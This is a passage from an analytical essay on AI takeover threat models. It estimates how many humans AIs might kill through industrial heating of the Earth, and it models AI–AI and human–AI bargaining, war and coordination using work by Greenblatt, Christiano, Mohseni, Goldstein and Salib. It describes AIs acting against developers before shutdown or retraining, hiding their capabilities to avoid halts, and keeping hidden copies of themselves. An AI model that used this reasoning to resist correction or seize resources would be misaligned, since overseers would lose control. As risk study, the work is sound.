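| 42°C | Loss of much of the Earth's water | 172 | 12 | 840 years | 12 years |

Humanity would have centuries to notice the problem and change course at 1 percent growth, but only three years separate the first row from the last at one doubling a year.

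The formula probably understates the danger, because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. It gives about 1.2°C of warming for a hundredfold increase in energy use, compared with about 3°C with feedbacks. The real thresholds may therefore come one or two doublings of energy use sooner. The oceans would take some years to heat up, which would delay the damage but not prevent it.

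An economy run by machines might double even faster than once a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on what American industries buy from each other to estimate how fast the whole economy could copy itself if labour were free. Binder argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. A later part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other shortcuts, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Energy use might grow somewhat more slowly than output, but factories can't grow a thousandfold on today's power supply.

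Solar panels on the ground would cut the added heat by at most 70 percent, by Balbi and Lingam's calculation, because they absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. That would allow less than two more doublings of energy use. The panels would also take up land. A thousand times today's energy use is about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet, and sunlight supplies about 340 before clouds and air reflect or absorb some of it. Even perfect panels would have to cover 12 percent of the Earth's surface, an area equal to about 40 percent of the land. Panels that turned 30 percent of the light into power would need more land than there is. They could displace forests and farms before the heat became deadly.

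Balbi and Lingam see three likely futures for a species whose energy use keeps growing. It can die out, stop growing, or move its industry into space or onto lifeless worlds. AIs could leave Earth more easily than humans could. They could keep it livable by limiting their industry here and growing elsewhere, although they would lose some time by starting with less.

### What the delay would cost

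Christiano guessed in 2023 that keeping the Earth livable enough for humans to survive would slow an AI society's expansion by something more like a month than a year. He put the gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths, gives similar figures but estimates the delays from sparing humans and sparing the Earth separately. He thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. They would give up well under a billionth of everything they could ever reach. In a later discussion of the notes, he estimated that sparing the Earth would take less than three years, and probably less than one.

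Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, offers an independent check on these fractions. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the volume that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, or three galaxies. An AI that pauses for a month reaches every later stage of its expansion a month late, so it loses about one part in 60 billion of that volume. If it pauses for three years, it loses about three parts in 5 billion. The AI might even gain more than it loses, since Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. The calculation assumes that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as most cosmologists expect.

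Keeping the Earth livable uses up resources almost entirely through delay. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans an entire star in the long run would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources. A month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or billions of stars.

| What the AIs preserve | Estimated delay | Share of reachable resources | State of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of human brains, run on computers | Long enough to scan everyone | Perhaps a trillionth | Possibly destroyed |
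| Humans in shelters | Probably under a month | Well under a billionth | Possibly destroyed |
| A livable Earth | Probably under a year | Probably under a billionth | Livable |

Keeping people physically alive with the least delay to an AI's construction wouldn't protect the planet. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume building. To accept the longer delay needed to spare the Earth, the AI would have to value the living world, or people's wish to go on living in it.

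An AI that cared about other species might need relatively few resources to preserve the Earth, because leaving the planet alone might be easier than building shelters for the animals. One commenter on the notes objected that protecting whales and chimpanzees as well as humans would take far more resources, since somebody would have to untangle whole ecosystems. That difficulty is mainly a reason not to move the animals.

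### The same month in a race

These figures assume that nobody else gets ahead during the delay. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are the same size and both double every month. Later they will divide the new resources of space in proportion to their sizes. If only A pauses for a month to move people to safety, B ends up twice as large, and A gets a third of the resources instead of half. If both pause for that month, each still gets half, but the total is smaller by one part in 60 billion.

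In general, if both AIs double every T months and A alone pauses for t months, A's share is

1 / (1 + 2^(t/T)).

| Doubling time | A's share if it alone pauses for a month | A's share if it alone pauses for a year | A's share if both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.333 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| 4 months | 0.457 | 0.111 | 0.5 |
| 8 months | 0.478 | 0.261 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 0.486 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

How much A loses by pausing alone depends heavily on how fast the AIs grow. If they double every month, A loses a third of what it would have had by pausing for a month. If they double every year, it loses less than 3 percent, which an AI with a moderate concern for humans might accept. But even a 3 percent loss is more than a billion times what A would lose if the AIs paused together.

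A race threatens the planet (third column) more than it threatens people (second column). If protecting the Earth takes a year and the AIs double their resources every four months, an AI that protects it alone ends up with 11 percent of the resources. Racing AIs could therefore be able to shelter people but unable to keep the Earth livable.

A might lose even more than the table shows, because B could use its new strength to attack instead of agreeing to a split. But a binding agreement to split space equally, however large each AI grew, would remove the penalty for pausing without limiting growth. B would want to break that agreement once it was larger than A, which is Powell's commitment problem again.

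An agreement to pause would also tempt both sides to cheat. If A stopped and B secretly kept building for the month, B would end up with two thirds. Large factories would be hard to hide because a rival's satellites could detect their heat as infrared light. Balbi and Lingam list the heat of cities among the signs astronomers might use to find distant civilisations. Design work is much easier to hide. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, covers why competition makes it hard to sustain a choice to grow slowly.

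A single holdout could keep the agreement from protecting the planet. Suppose ten equal AIs share the Earth and nine of them stop growing for good. The tenth needs a little over three extra doublings to produce as much heat as all ten would have. If it doubles every month, the other nine have delayed the harm to the oceans by less than four months. Greenblatt similarly argues that if only some of the AIs want to expand quickly, rapid expansion will happen anyway unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight to stop it.

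### Cheap only for an AI that cares

Suppose A would give up a millionth of its resources to keep humans alive. In a race with yearly doubling, pausing for a month to save them would make A lose nearly 30,000 times that much, so A lets them die. If B pauses too, A loses only one part in 60 billion, and it would be willing to give up 60,000 times more than that.

B doesn't have to care about humans for this to work. It loses one part in 60 billion of its own share by waiting, and A could easily compensate it. B might hold out for more if it knew how much A was willing to pay, but a deal at any price up to A's limit would still save people. If neither AI places any value on humans, even a trillionth is too expensive. (Whether any AI would speak up for humans in such a negotiation is a separate question.)

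It is also unclear whether a slight concern for humans would lead an AI to give up even a tiny share. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared the choice to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. Likewise, an AI with a billion galaxies might like humans slightly and still prefer to use the last one, with its hundred billion stars, for something else.

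Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, even after learning how much that billionth could achieve. He thinks this concern is fairly natural, since even quite utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. But he accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare anyone. His answer clarifies the assumption but doesn't show that AIs would meet it, and training an AI to maximise one quantity could easily produce one like the peach buyer.

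An AI could also have the right kind of concern and never act on it. Large human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work, even when those goals need few resources. Greenblatt thinks AIs would probably do better, because the goal would be a small addition to an enormous building project they were already planning.

### How Greenblatt gets to half

Greenblatt estimates that about half of all people would die after a takeover. He starts with an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. They might care a little themselves, or others who care, such as aliens they meet later, might pay them. He then puts the chance that a slight motive isn't enough at about 20 percent, and lowers this to 15 percent because some AIs would have a much stronger one. Humans therefore have about a 72 percent chance of surviving the growth of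 industry (0.85 for having a motive times 0.85 for it being enough). Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, which raises the chance to about 75 percent.

He then adds the other ways people could die:

| Cause | Chance of killing a large fraction of people | Chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% die on average if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5% |

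The last column adds up to about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The total is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

He gives failed coordination, impatience and error as reasons why a slight motive might not be enough. He doesn't say how much each contributes, but even if races between AIs accounted for the entire 15 percent, perfect coordination would prevent industrial mass death in at most about 13 percent of takeovers (0.85 × 0.15). That is roughly half the danger he assigns to industry. Most of the rest comes from AIs with no motive to spare anyone, and an agreement to slow down wouldn't change that.

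The limit applies to takeovers in general, including those by a single AI with no rivals. In a multipolar world, failed coordination should account for more of the deaths. It could also make the takeover itself deadlier, because an AI that fears a rival's coup has a reason to attempt its own first, even at greater risk.

Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic after the discussion. He raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of all people, or do something similarly bad to them, to perhaps 35 percent. He also put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to give up more than one ten-billionth of their resources at about 35 percent. By Ord's figures, an AI at that threshold would accept a month's delay but not a year's, so it would build the shelters but not keep the Earth livable.

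### Almost everyone or almost no one

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Levin expects deaths to be either very few or nearly total. He gives a 63 percent chance that fewer than 1 percent of people die, an 8 percent chance that between 1 and 99 percent die, and a 29 percent chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny fraction survive in zoo-like conditions. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

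One of his reasons is that people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He also expects human defences to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and then the death rate can jump more than tenfold. Armies, power grids and supply chains might likewise hold for a while and then collapse together.

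Levin compares killing about half of humanity to an airliner crash that kills half the passengers. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board. Electronics can survive in many more climates than people can, so an AI that remade the planet for its machines would be unlikely to stop at a climate that killed only half of us. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the consequences carefully. When current models defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory or openly malicious persona, and an advanced AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

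The two forecasts, 50 and 89 percent, are more alike than they look. Greenblatt's 50 percent is an average that includes a 25 percent chance that everyone dies. The larger disagreement is about how often AIs would take over and leave most people alive.

Levin's argument about resistance is strongest for AIs that are only slightly more powerful than humanity, or that are busy fighting each other. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could make humans almost harmless without killing them, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. People would also have much less reason to resist if the AIs agreed to limit industry enough to keep the Earth livable than if they planned only to build shelters while the oceans warmed.

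The airliner comparison fits accidents better than choices, and an AI that builds shelters has to choose how many places to provide. If it made room for 80 million people, about 99 percent of humanity would die, but the species would survive. Levin's doubts about whether AIs would be rational are harder to answer. They weaken the case for expecting peace as well as mercy, because an irrational AI might also break an agreement that benefits it.

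### AIs in a hurry

The estimate of a billionth assumes that an AI values a galaxy it will reach in ten billion years as much as one it could have now. If it values the future less, it loses more from each month of delay, even when its rivals wait too.

The effect is large even for an AI that seems patient by human standards. If an AI values everything 3 percent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to gain by about 0.25 percent, or roughly 150 million times Ord's figure. Greenblatt considers an AI too impatient for a slight motive to be enough if a month's delay reduces that value by much more than a millionth. A discount of just over 0.001 percent a year already reduces it by a millionth over a month.

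Distant galaxies are worth almost nothing to an impatient AI that cares mainly about the next few decades. Most of what it wants is on the Earth or nearby, so leaving the planet to humans would mean giving up a substantial part of what the AIs have to divide.

Suppose both AIs double every year and value everything half as much for each year they have to wait. If A paused alone for a month, it would lose about 8 percent of what it hopes to gain, partly because its share would shrink and partly because it would have to wait. If B paused as well, A would keep its share but still lose almost 6 percent by waiting. By agreeing to pause together, A would avoid only about a third of the loss from pausing alone, whereas two perfectly patient AIs would avoid nearly all of it.

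Greenblatt thinks impatience makes a takeover less likely. If seizing power takes years, an impatient AI gains less from it and has more reason to accept whatever humans can offer immediately.

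## Would a peace among AIs include humans?

A joint limit on industry could let the AIs keep the Earth livable while giving up very little, but someone in the negotiation still has to want a livable Earth. Humans could be a party to the agreement, able to bargain for themselves and to refuse. They could be a ward, with no say but with a protector among the parties. Or they could be bystanders, with neither.

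| Position | Source of protection | What it protects against | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Humans can supply, withhold or destroy something the AIs want | Terms worse than humans could get by refusing | The AIs stop needing and fearing humans |
| Ward | An AI with a say in the agreement cares about humans | Harms that this AI recognises and can afford to prevent | The AI changes, loses influence or turns out to care about something else |
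| Bystander | None | Only damage that the AIs avoid for their own reasons | Any change in what the AIs need |

Being a party to the agreement guarantees humans no more than they could get by walking away from it. They could do much better if an AI with large resources looked after them, but that AI would decide what counts as doing well. Humans might also benefit by chance from an agreement that wasn't made for them, for example if two AIs banned nuclear attacks to protect their own factories.

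People already protect some animals and not others. Nobody respected the property rights of dodos, for example. The law does protect pets and some ecosystems, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it does so because humans happen to like them.

### Retiring among machines

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that humans should care more about whether AIs obey the law than about whether they share human values. Wei Dai quotes the central passage in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. If the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans, people could live comfortably on what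 they own. The rob

 economy would be so rich that even a small investment would buy a lot.

Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need such law, because their joint successor would have no separate interests to bring into conflict in court. If so, preserving human legal institutions into the age of AI would do little to protect humans.

This reply is weaker if merging turns out to be hard. An AI might keep a hidden copy of itself, or refuse to join a successor that would ignore its goals. AIs that stayed separate would still need rules about who owns what.

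Yudkowsky and Soares expect those rules to leave humans out. If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen, you don't conclude that he will rob his neighbours. An AI could likewise take human property without alarming other AIs, especially if they can inspect its mind and confirm that it would never steal from them. Humans can't join such arrangements. If an AI invited them to help design a new AI that both sides could trust, they probably couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

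Daniel Kokotajlo compares advanced AIs to the European powers, which fought each other constantly and still divided up much of the world. The laws that kept the peace among those powers did not protect the peoples they colonised.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. They claim to know that humans would soon hold the real power, but not how the arrangement would end.

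The mouse city is a less convincing comparison than the hen. Mice can't understand a law or object when someone breaks it. Retirees can't defend their savings by force, yet they usually keep them. One reason is that younger people expect to grow old and don't want to live under a government that robs the old. AIs might reason similarly. This year's most capable model could be obsolete next year, which would give it a selfish interest in rules that protect the weak.

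But AIs could write a rule that protects obsolete AIs and nobody else. An AI that expects to fall behind can bind its successors while it is still strong, and check the code that binds them. AIs could easily tell a human from an old AI, so Hanson needs to give some further reason why they would treat the two alike.

Timing also makes human property harder to protect. Humans now own nearly all the land, chips and power stations, so when AIs first become able to take these things, most of them will belong to humans. Once the AIs have industry all over the solar system, they could respect human property while giving up very little, but the law protecting it would have to last until then.

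### Giving AIs something to lose

Humans would have a more secure place in the peace if the AIs had something to gain from dealing with them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that governments let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Corporations already have these rights, although they aren't human and pursue goals of their own.

Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent, so it has reason to shut the first one down or retrain it. An AI that foresees this has reason to act before the company does. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with these payoffs (humans first):

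| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because they already expect to lose everything. Giving them a right not to be switched off doesn't help either, because humans would gain by violating it and the AIs know that. The two sides could sign a contract not to fight, but whoever broke it and won would control or destroy the courts meant to enforce it.

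Courts can enforce smaller contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful surprise attack, and the trading can continue.

Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But enough impatience can make an attack the better choice however long the trading could last. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, less than an attack is worth. Trading is better only if the value falls by less than 0.06 percent per trade. For daily trades, this allows a discount of about 20 percent a year, and a fairly patient AI would easily stay below that. Yearly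 trades would require far more patience.

The prospect of human obsolescence has a similar effect. If the AIs expect humans to have nothing to offer after 1,000 trades, they expect to earn only 3,000 from peace. A known end date is even more dangerous, because humans who foresee an attack near the end have reason to attack earlier. Salib and Goldstein assume there is no such date.

Trust matters even when trade is worth more than war. If a long future of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should trade only if it is more than 50 percent sure the other won't attack. If trade is worth 10,000, each needs to be only about 17 percent sure. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help build this trust by giving millions of people the same expectation of how others will treat AIs.

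There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence is all about humans, and neither side was about to make the other's work worthless.

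Trade could also give humans an ally in a dispute between AIs. If one AI earns a lot from human customers and workers, it has a selfish reason to oppose a war that would kill them, even if the other AI has no such reason.

The proposal is deliberately limited. It would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, because either could suddenly change the balance of power. It would also deny AIs broad privacy, because humans need to know how strong the AIs are. It says legal rights probably wouldn't restrain an AI that could reliably overpower humanity.

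### When human work stops paying

In the long run, the proposal depends on human work remaining valuable to AIs that are better at everything. Salib and Goldstein illustrate how this could happen with a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that time is worth $500, so she pays a slower accountant $300. The accountant has what economists call a comparative advantage.

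AIs can copy themselves, so they are more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. Suppose an AI can repair a server using one hour of chip time and one unit of energy. A human worker uses no chip time but needs five units of energy for food, heating and other needs. If the AI values an hour of chip time as much as ten units of energy, doing the repair itself uses the equivalent of eleven units, so it hires the human. If chips become plentiful and an hour is worth only two units, doing the repair itself uses the equivalent of three, so it has no reason to hire the human, who still needs five. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to let humans starve.

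Chips probably wouldn't stay scarce forever, because AIs could use energy to make more of them. Human workers also need a climate they can survive in. To employ people who live outdoors, AIs would have to keep industry on Earth below the level that overheats the planet. If heat limited the AIs' growth, they would have to give up a great deal of it to employ these people, however little each worker ate. The AIs might still find it worthwhile to keep a few thousand specialists in cooled buildings.

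### Why a war with humans would be hard to limit

If trade fails and AIs and humans fight, the war could damage the Earth even if the AIs are at peace with one another. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the bargaining theory of war to argue that humans and AIs would find it unusually difficult to reach agreement.

One obstacle to peace between humans and AIs is that they may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake and the winner would take the rest. Humans think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, so they expect to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent by fighting. The AIs think their own chance is 60 percent, so they expect 48 percent. No peaceful division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting, because those shares add up to 104 percent.

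Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement for several reasons. No AI has ever fought humanity, and a score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory. Some human weapons, such as diseases, may be useless against machines. People may also assume that AIs will always be docile and so see no need to bargain.

Another obstacle is that the most important bargains would change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and one that gains the right to improve itself becomes stronger. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights in 1967, where whichever side held the high ground would have had a decisive military advantage. Even a limited right to self-improvement shifts power a little, so there is no obvious compromise.

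The two sides might at least try to limit the war. In Goldstein's example, each gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. It makes sense for a side to hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, so both need to expect the same limit.

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that people expect each other to choose. If you ask people to pick the same positive number without talking, they tend to pick 1. In war, focal points include shorelines, national borders and the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives. They often work because both sides have something similar to protect. A country that spares enemy cities can hope that the enemy will do the same.

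Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians, cities or farms. A rule against scorched-earth tactics would then protect only humans, because the AIs would have nothing equivalent to farmland for humans to spare in return. Human cities also contain many data centres, so humans might be unable to attack the AIs without killing their own people.

Two AIs could agree on limits more easily than humans and AIs could, since both AIs would have data centres and chip plants to protect. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so focal points matter less for them than for the players in Schelling's games, who could not communicate. But talking doesn't give humans anything to offer AIs in exchange for keeping their farmland.

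Some of Goldstein's remedies would create the missing symmetry. Humans could give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides had borders to respect. They could also revive the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published price list, which would match each human city with a computing centre. The list might work between powers of similar strength, which is the only case Goldstein considers. It would not deter a side that could destroy all of the other's listed sites without fear of retaliation.

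### How much leverage is enough

Even a peaceful agreement can leave humans worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models this by treating humans and AIs as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. (Mutualism is the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners.)

Let x be the share humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce with all the resources and no human help. Let γ be the fraction of its full output that humans could destroy if talks failed. An AI that doesn't care about humans will agree to give them enough only if

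x < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose humans need 10 percent of the AI's output and can't do any damage. If the AI could produce 85 percent of that output without them, their help is worth up to 15 percent, so a deal could give them what they need and still benefit the AI. If it could produce 95 percent alone, their help is worth only 5 percent and no such deal exists. The AI's capability matters only indirectly, through how much it needs human help. Even a brilliant AI would have to give people a share of its output if it couldn't run a power station without them.

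Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AIs will need humans less as they become more capable, and that the damage humans can do will shrink relative to what AIs produce. The first assumption could fail if new kinds of human work keep appearing. But both are plausible, and there are some discouraging precedents. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which most complex cells rely on, after it acquired another way to do their essential job.

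Even humans who are useful to the AIs can gain little from an agreement. If many groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group has leverage only if it controls something the AIs can't get elsewhere. So the owners of the only advanced chip plants might be included in the agreement while everyone else on Earth is left out.

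Hanson's argument relies on institutions rather than on AIs' goodwill. Mohseni replies that a law can keep binding AIs after humans have lost their leverage only if somebody enforces it. The enforcer could be another AI, in which case its concern for humans matters, or a constraint built into the AIs, which is a form of alignment. On this view, the humans Hanson describes as comfortable retirees would be wards who depend on AIs to protect them.

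Mohseni then asks how much an AI would have to care about human welfare. Let κ be the AI's output from each unit of resources, on the same scale as human welfare. If the AI needs nobody and can dictate terms, then under the model's standard measure of human welfare, the weight it places on that welfare has to exceed κ / (κ + 1/(ex)), where e is about 2.718.

| Share of resources humans need | AI's output per unit (κ) | Weight the AI must give human welfare |
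|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100 | 96% |
| One tenth | 1,000 | 99.6% |
| One thousandth | 1,000 | 73% |
| One billionth | 1,000 | 0.0003% |

The exact percentages depend on the units, as Mohseni warns. But the table helps explain why Mohseni concludes that AIs with insatiable goals would need almost perfect alignment, while Christiano and Greenblatt think very slight concern for humans could be enough. Mohseni's conclusion fits a contest over the Earth, where a livable climate takes up a large share of the available resources. Christiano and Greenblatt's more hopeful view fits a patient AI that expects to use billions of galaxies. Mohseni accepts that the required alignment stays well short of perfect if human needs shrink as fast as the AI's abilities grow.

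Humans have more leverage now than they are likely to have later, so Mohseni recommends binding AIs to future terms while people can still halt their development. Without a binding promise, people might sensibly halt development even though both sides could have gained from continuing. But a rule that halts any AI above a certain level of ability would give every such AI, including a well-meaning one, a reason to hide what it can do. This would worsen the disagreement about strength that Goldstein describes.

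### One AI that cares

If humans have lost their leverage and can't win a war, then in the bargaining model the AIs would give them at most what the AIs would lose by defeating them. If the AIs would lose nothing, humans get nothing as a party to the bargain.

Even a small ability to harm AIs might be enough for humans to be included in a peace, because patient AIs that slow down together could keep the Earth livable with very few resources. If doing so takes a billionth of their resources, humans would need to be able to do slightly more than a billionth's worth of damage, for example by delaying the AIs longer than sparing the Earth would. Christiano's estimate suggests that they couldn't. If AIs can make humans almost harmless with less than a trillionth of their resources, avoiding the damage humans could do is worth less than a thousandth of what keeping the Earth livable would take.

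Humans could try to make a takeover more damaging to the AIs. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources the AIs value if they took over. It would protect people only if the AIs believed the threat and couldn't disable the system, and setting it off might ruin the Earth.

Humans could do much better as wards of an AI that cares about them. Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, each control a third of all resources, and sparing the Earth would take a billionth of what each one has. B and C don't care about humans, but A would give up a millionth of its share to save them.

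Together, the three would lose one billionth of the total. A is willing to give up a third of a millionth, or about 333 billionths. That is enough to cover its own loss and fully compensate B and C, with about 332 billionths left to make the deal more attractive.

With these numbers, A needs to control only a little more than a thousandth of all resources to make the purchase. If the AIs built a joint successor instead, A's goals would need slightly more than a thousandth of the weight in the successor's goals.

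This gives humans a reason to prefer many AIs to one. If each AI had a 35 percent chance of caring enough, the chance that at least one did would be about 73 percent with three AIs and 99 percent with ten. These figures hold only if the chances are independent, but rival companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text, so if one company's method fails to produce any concern for humans, the others may fail too. Having more AIs also raises the chance that one of them actively wants humans gone and will bid against A.

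If several AIs care about humans, each could hold back and leave the others to protect them. Mohseni treats care for humans as a public good. If A and B both want the Earth saved, each would rather the other contributed what is needed. They could solve this by each committing to contribute half if the other does too.

Over a longer period, the AIs that keep most for themselves might outgrow the generous ones. In Mohseni's model, selfish AIs spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share that generous AIs give away. If generous AIs give away 10 percent and a selfish AI has a 50 percent chance of losing 10 percent, the expected penalty is only 5 percent, so selfish AIs spread. The same penalty would be far more than enough to stop them if generous AIs gave away only a billionth.

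### What could spoil the purchase

If none of the AIs care about humans, they have no reason to leave humans even a tiny share of resources. A billionth of everything the AIs could ever reach is still several galaxies, and B and C would get nothing in return for giving those up.

A may also care about something that only resembles humans. Training could leave it with a fondness for human conversation, smiling faces or humanlike minds. Scans of human brains might satisfy such an AI using perhaps a trillionth of all resources, so it would have no reason to use a thousand times more on oceans and forests.

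Mohseni works out a mild version of this problem. If an AI gives half its weight to a measure that is only one-tenth about human welfare, it bargains as if it gave human welfare about 9 percent of the weight. The rest of the measure is a constant in this model, so the AI can't increase it. A real AI might be able to, and its affection would be dangerous if it could get more smiling faces by replacing people with machines that smile.

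A could also be too weak to have a say. If it holds less than a thousandth of all resources, it has too little to make the purchase. Even if it holds more, B and C might take its property instead of trading with it. The AIs most likely to care about people may be the ones that still accept human control, and Dai thinks such AIs would seemingly be unable to merge with AIs that don't accept it.

A's concern also gives B and C a reason to threaten the Earth. They may demand more from A than they would lose by sparing the Earth, and if they overestimate how much A will give, they won't reach a deal.

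Even if A successfully bargains for a beautiful planet for humans, they will still depend on A, which might never let them correct it. Mohseni shows that if people value being able to correct an AI, the AI needs to care about them to some degree even when its goals are modest, because it has to accept being corrected. The more effective human oversight is, the more the AI needs to care.

### What humans lose when AIs stop competing

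Rivalry between AIs can give humans influence that they would lose if the AIs made peace. Suppose A has 50 units of strength, B has 48 and humans have 3, and the stronger side always wins. A beats B if humans stay out, but B and humans together beat A, 51 to 50. Either AI would therefore promise humans a livable Earth in exchange for their support. Once A and B make peace and act together, humans have 3 units against their 98.

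Mohseni finds a similar effect in trade. AIs that compete for human partners bid up what humans receive until it equals the full value of their help, while AIs that bargain as a group have no reason to bid. Rival AIs might also tell humans about each other's hidden weapons or secret plans, but a peace agreement could forbid them from doing so.

For this reason, some ways of protecting humans from AIs conflict with the hope that AIs will coordinate. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs to make it harder for them to act together. He borrows an example from Schelling, in which one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty as long as the mob can't coordinate. But the differences in design would also make it harder for the AIs to settle their own disputes without a war.

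Playing one AI against another is also risky. If humans help A defeat B, they are left with 3 units against whatever remains of A's 50, and A no longer needs to keep its promise. Humans have influence only while neither AI wins and the two don't combine against them. Meanwhile, each AI still has reason to build as fast as it can. Humans would benefit most if the rivals agreed to limit weapons and industry but kept competing for human support, but nothing in the AIs' own interests makes them stop at that kind of peace.
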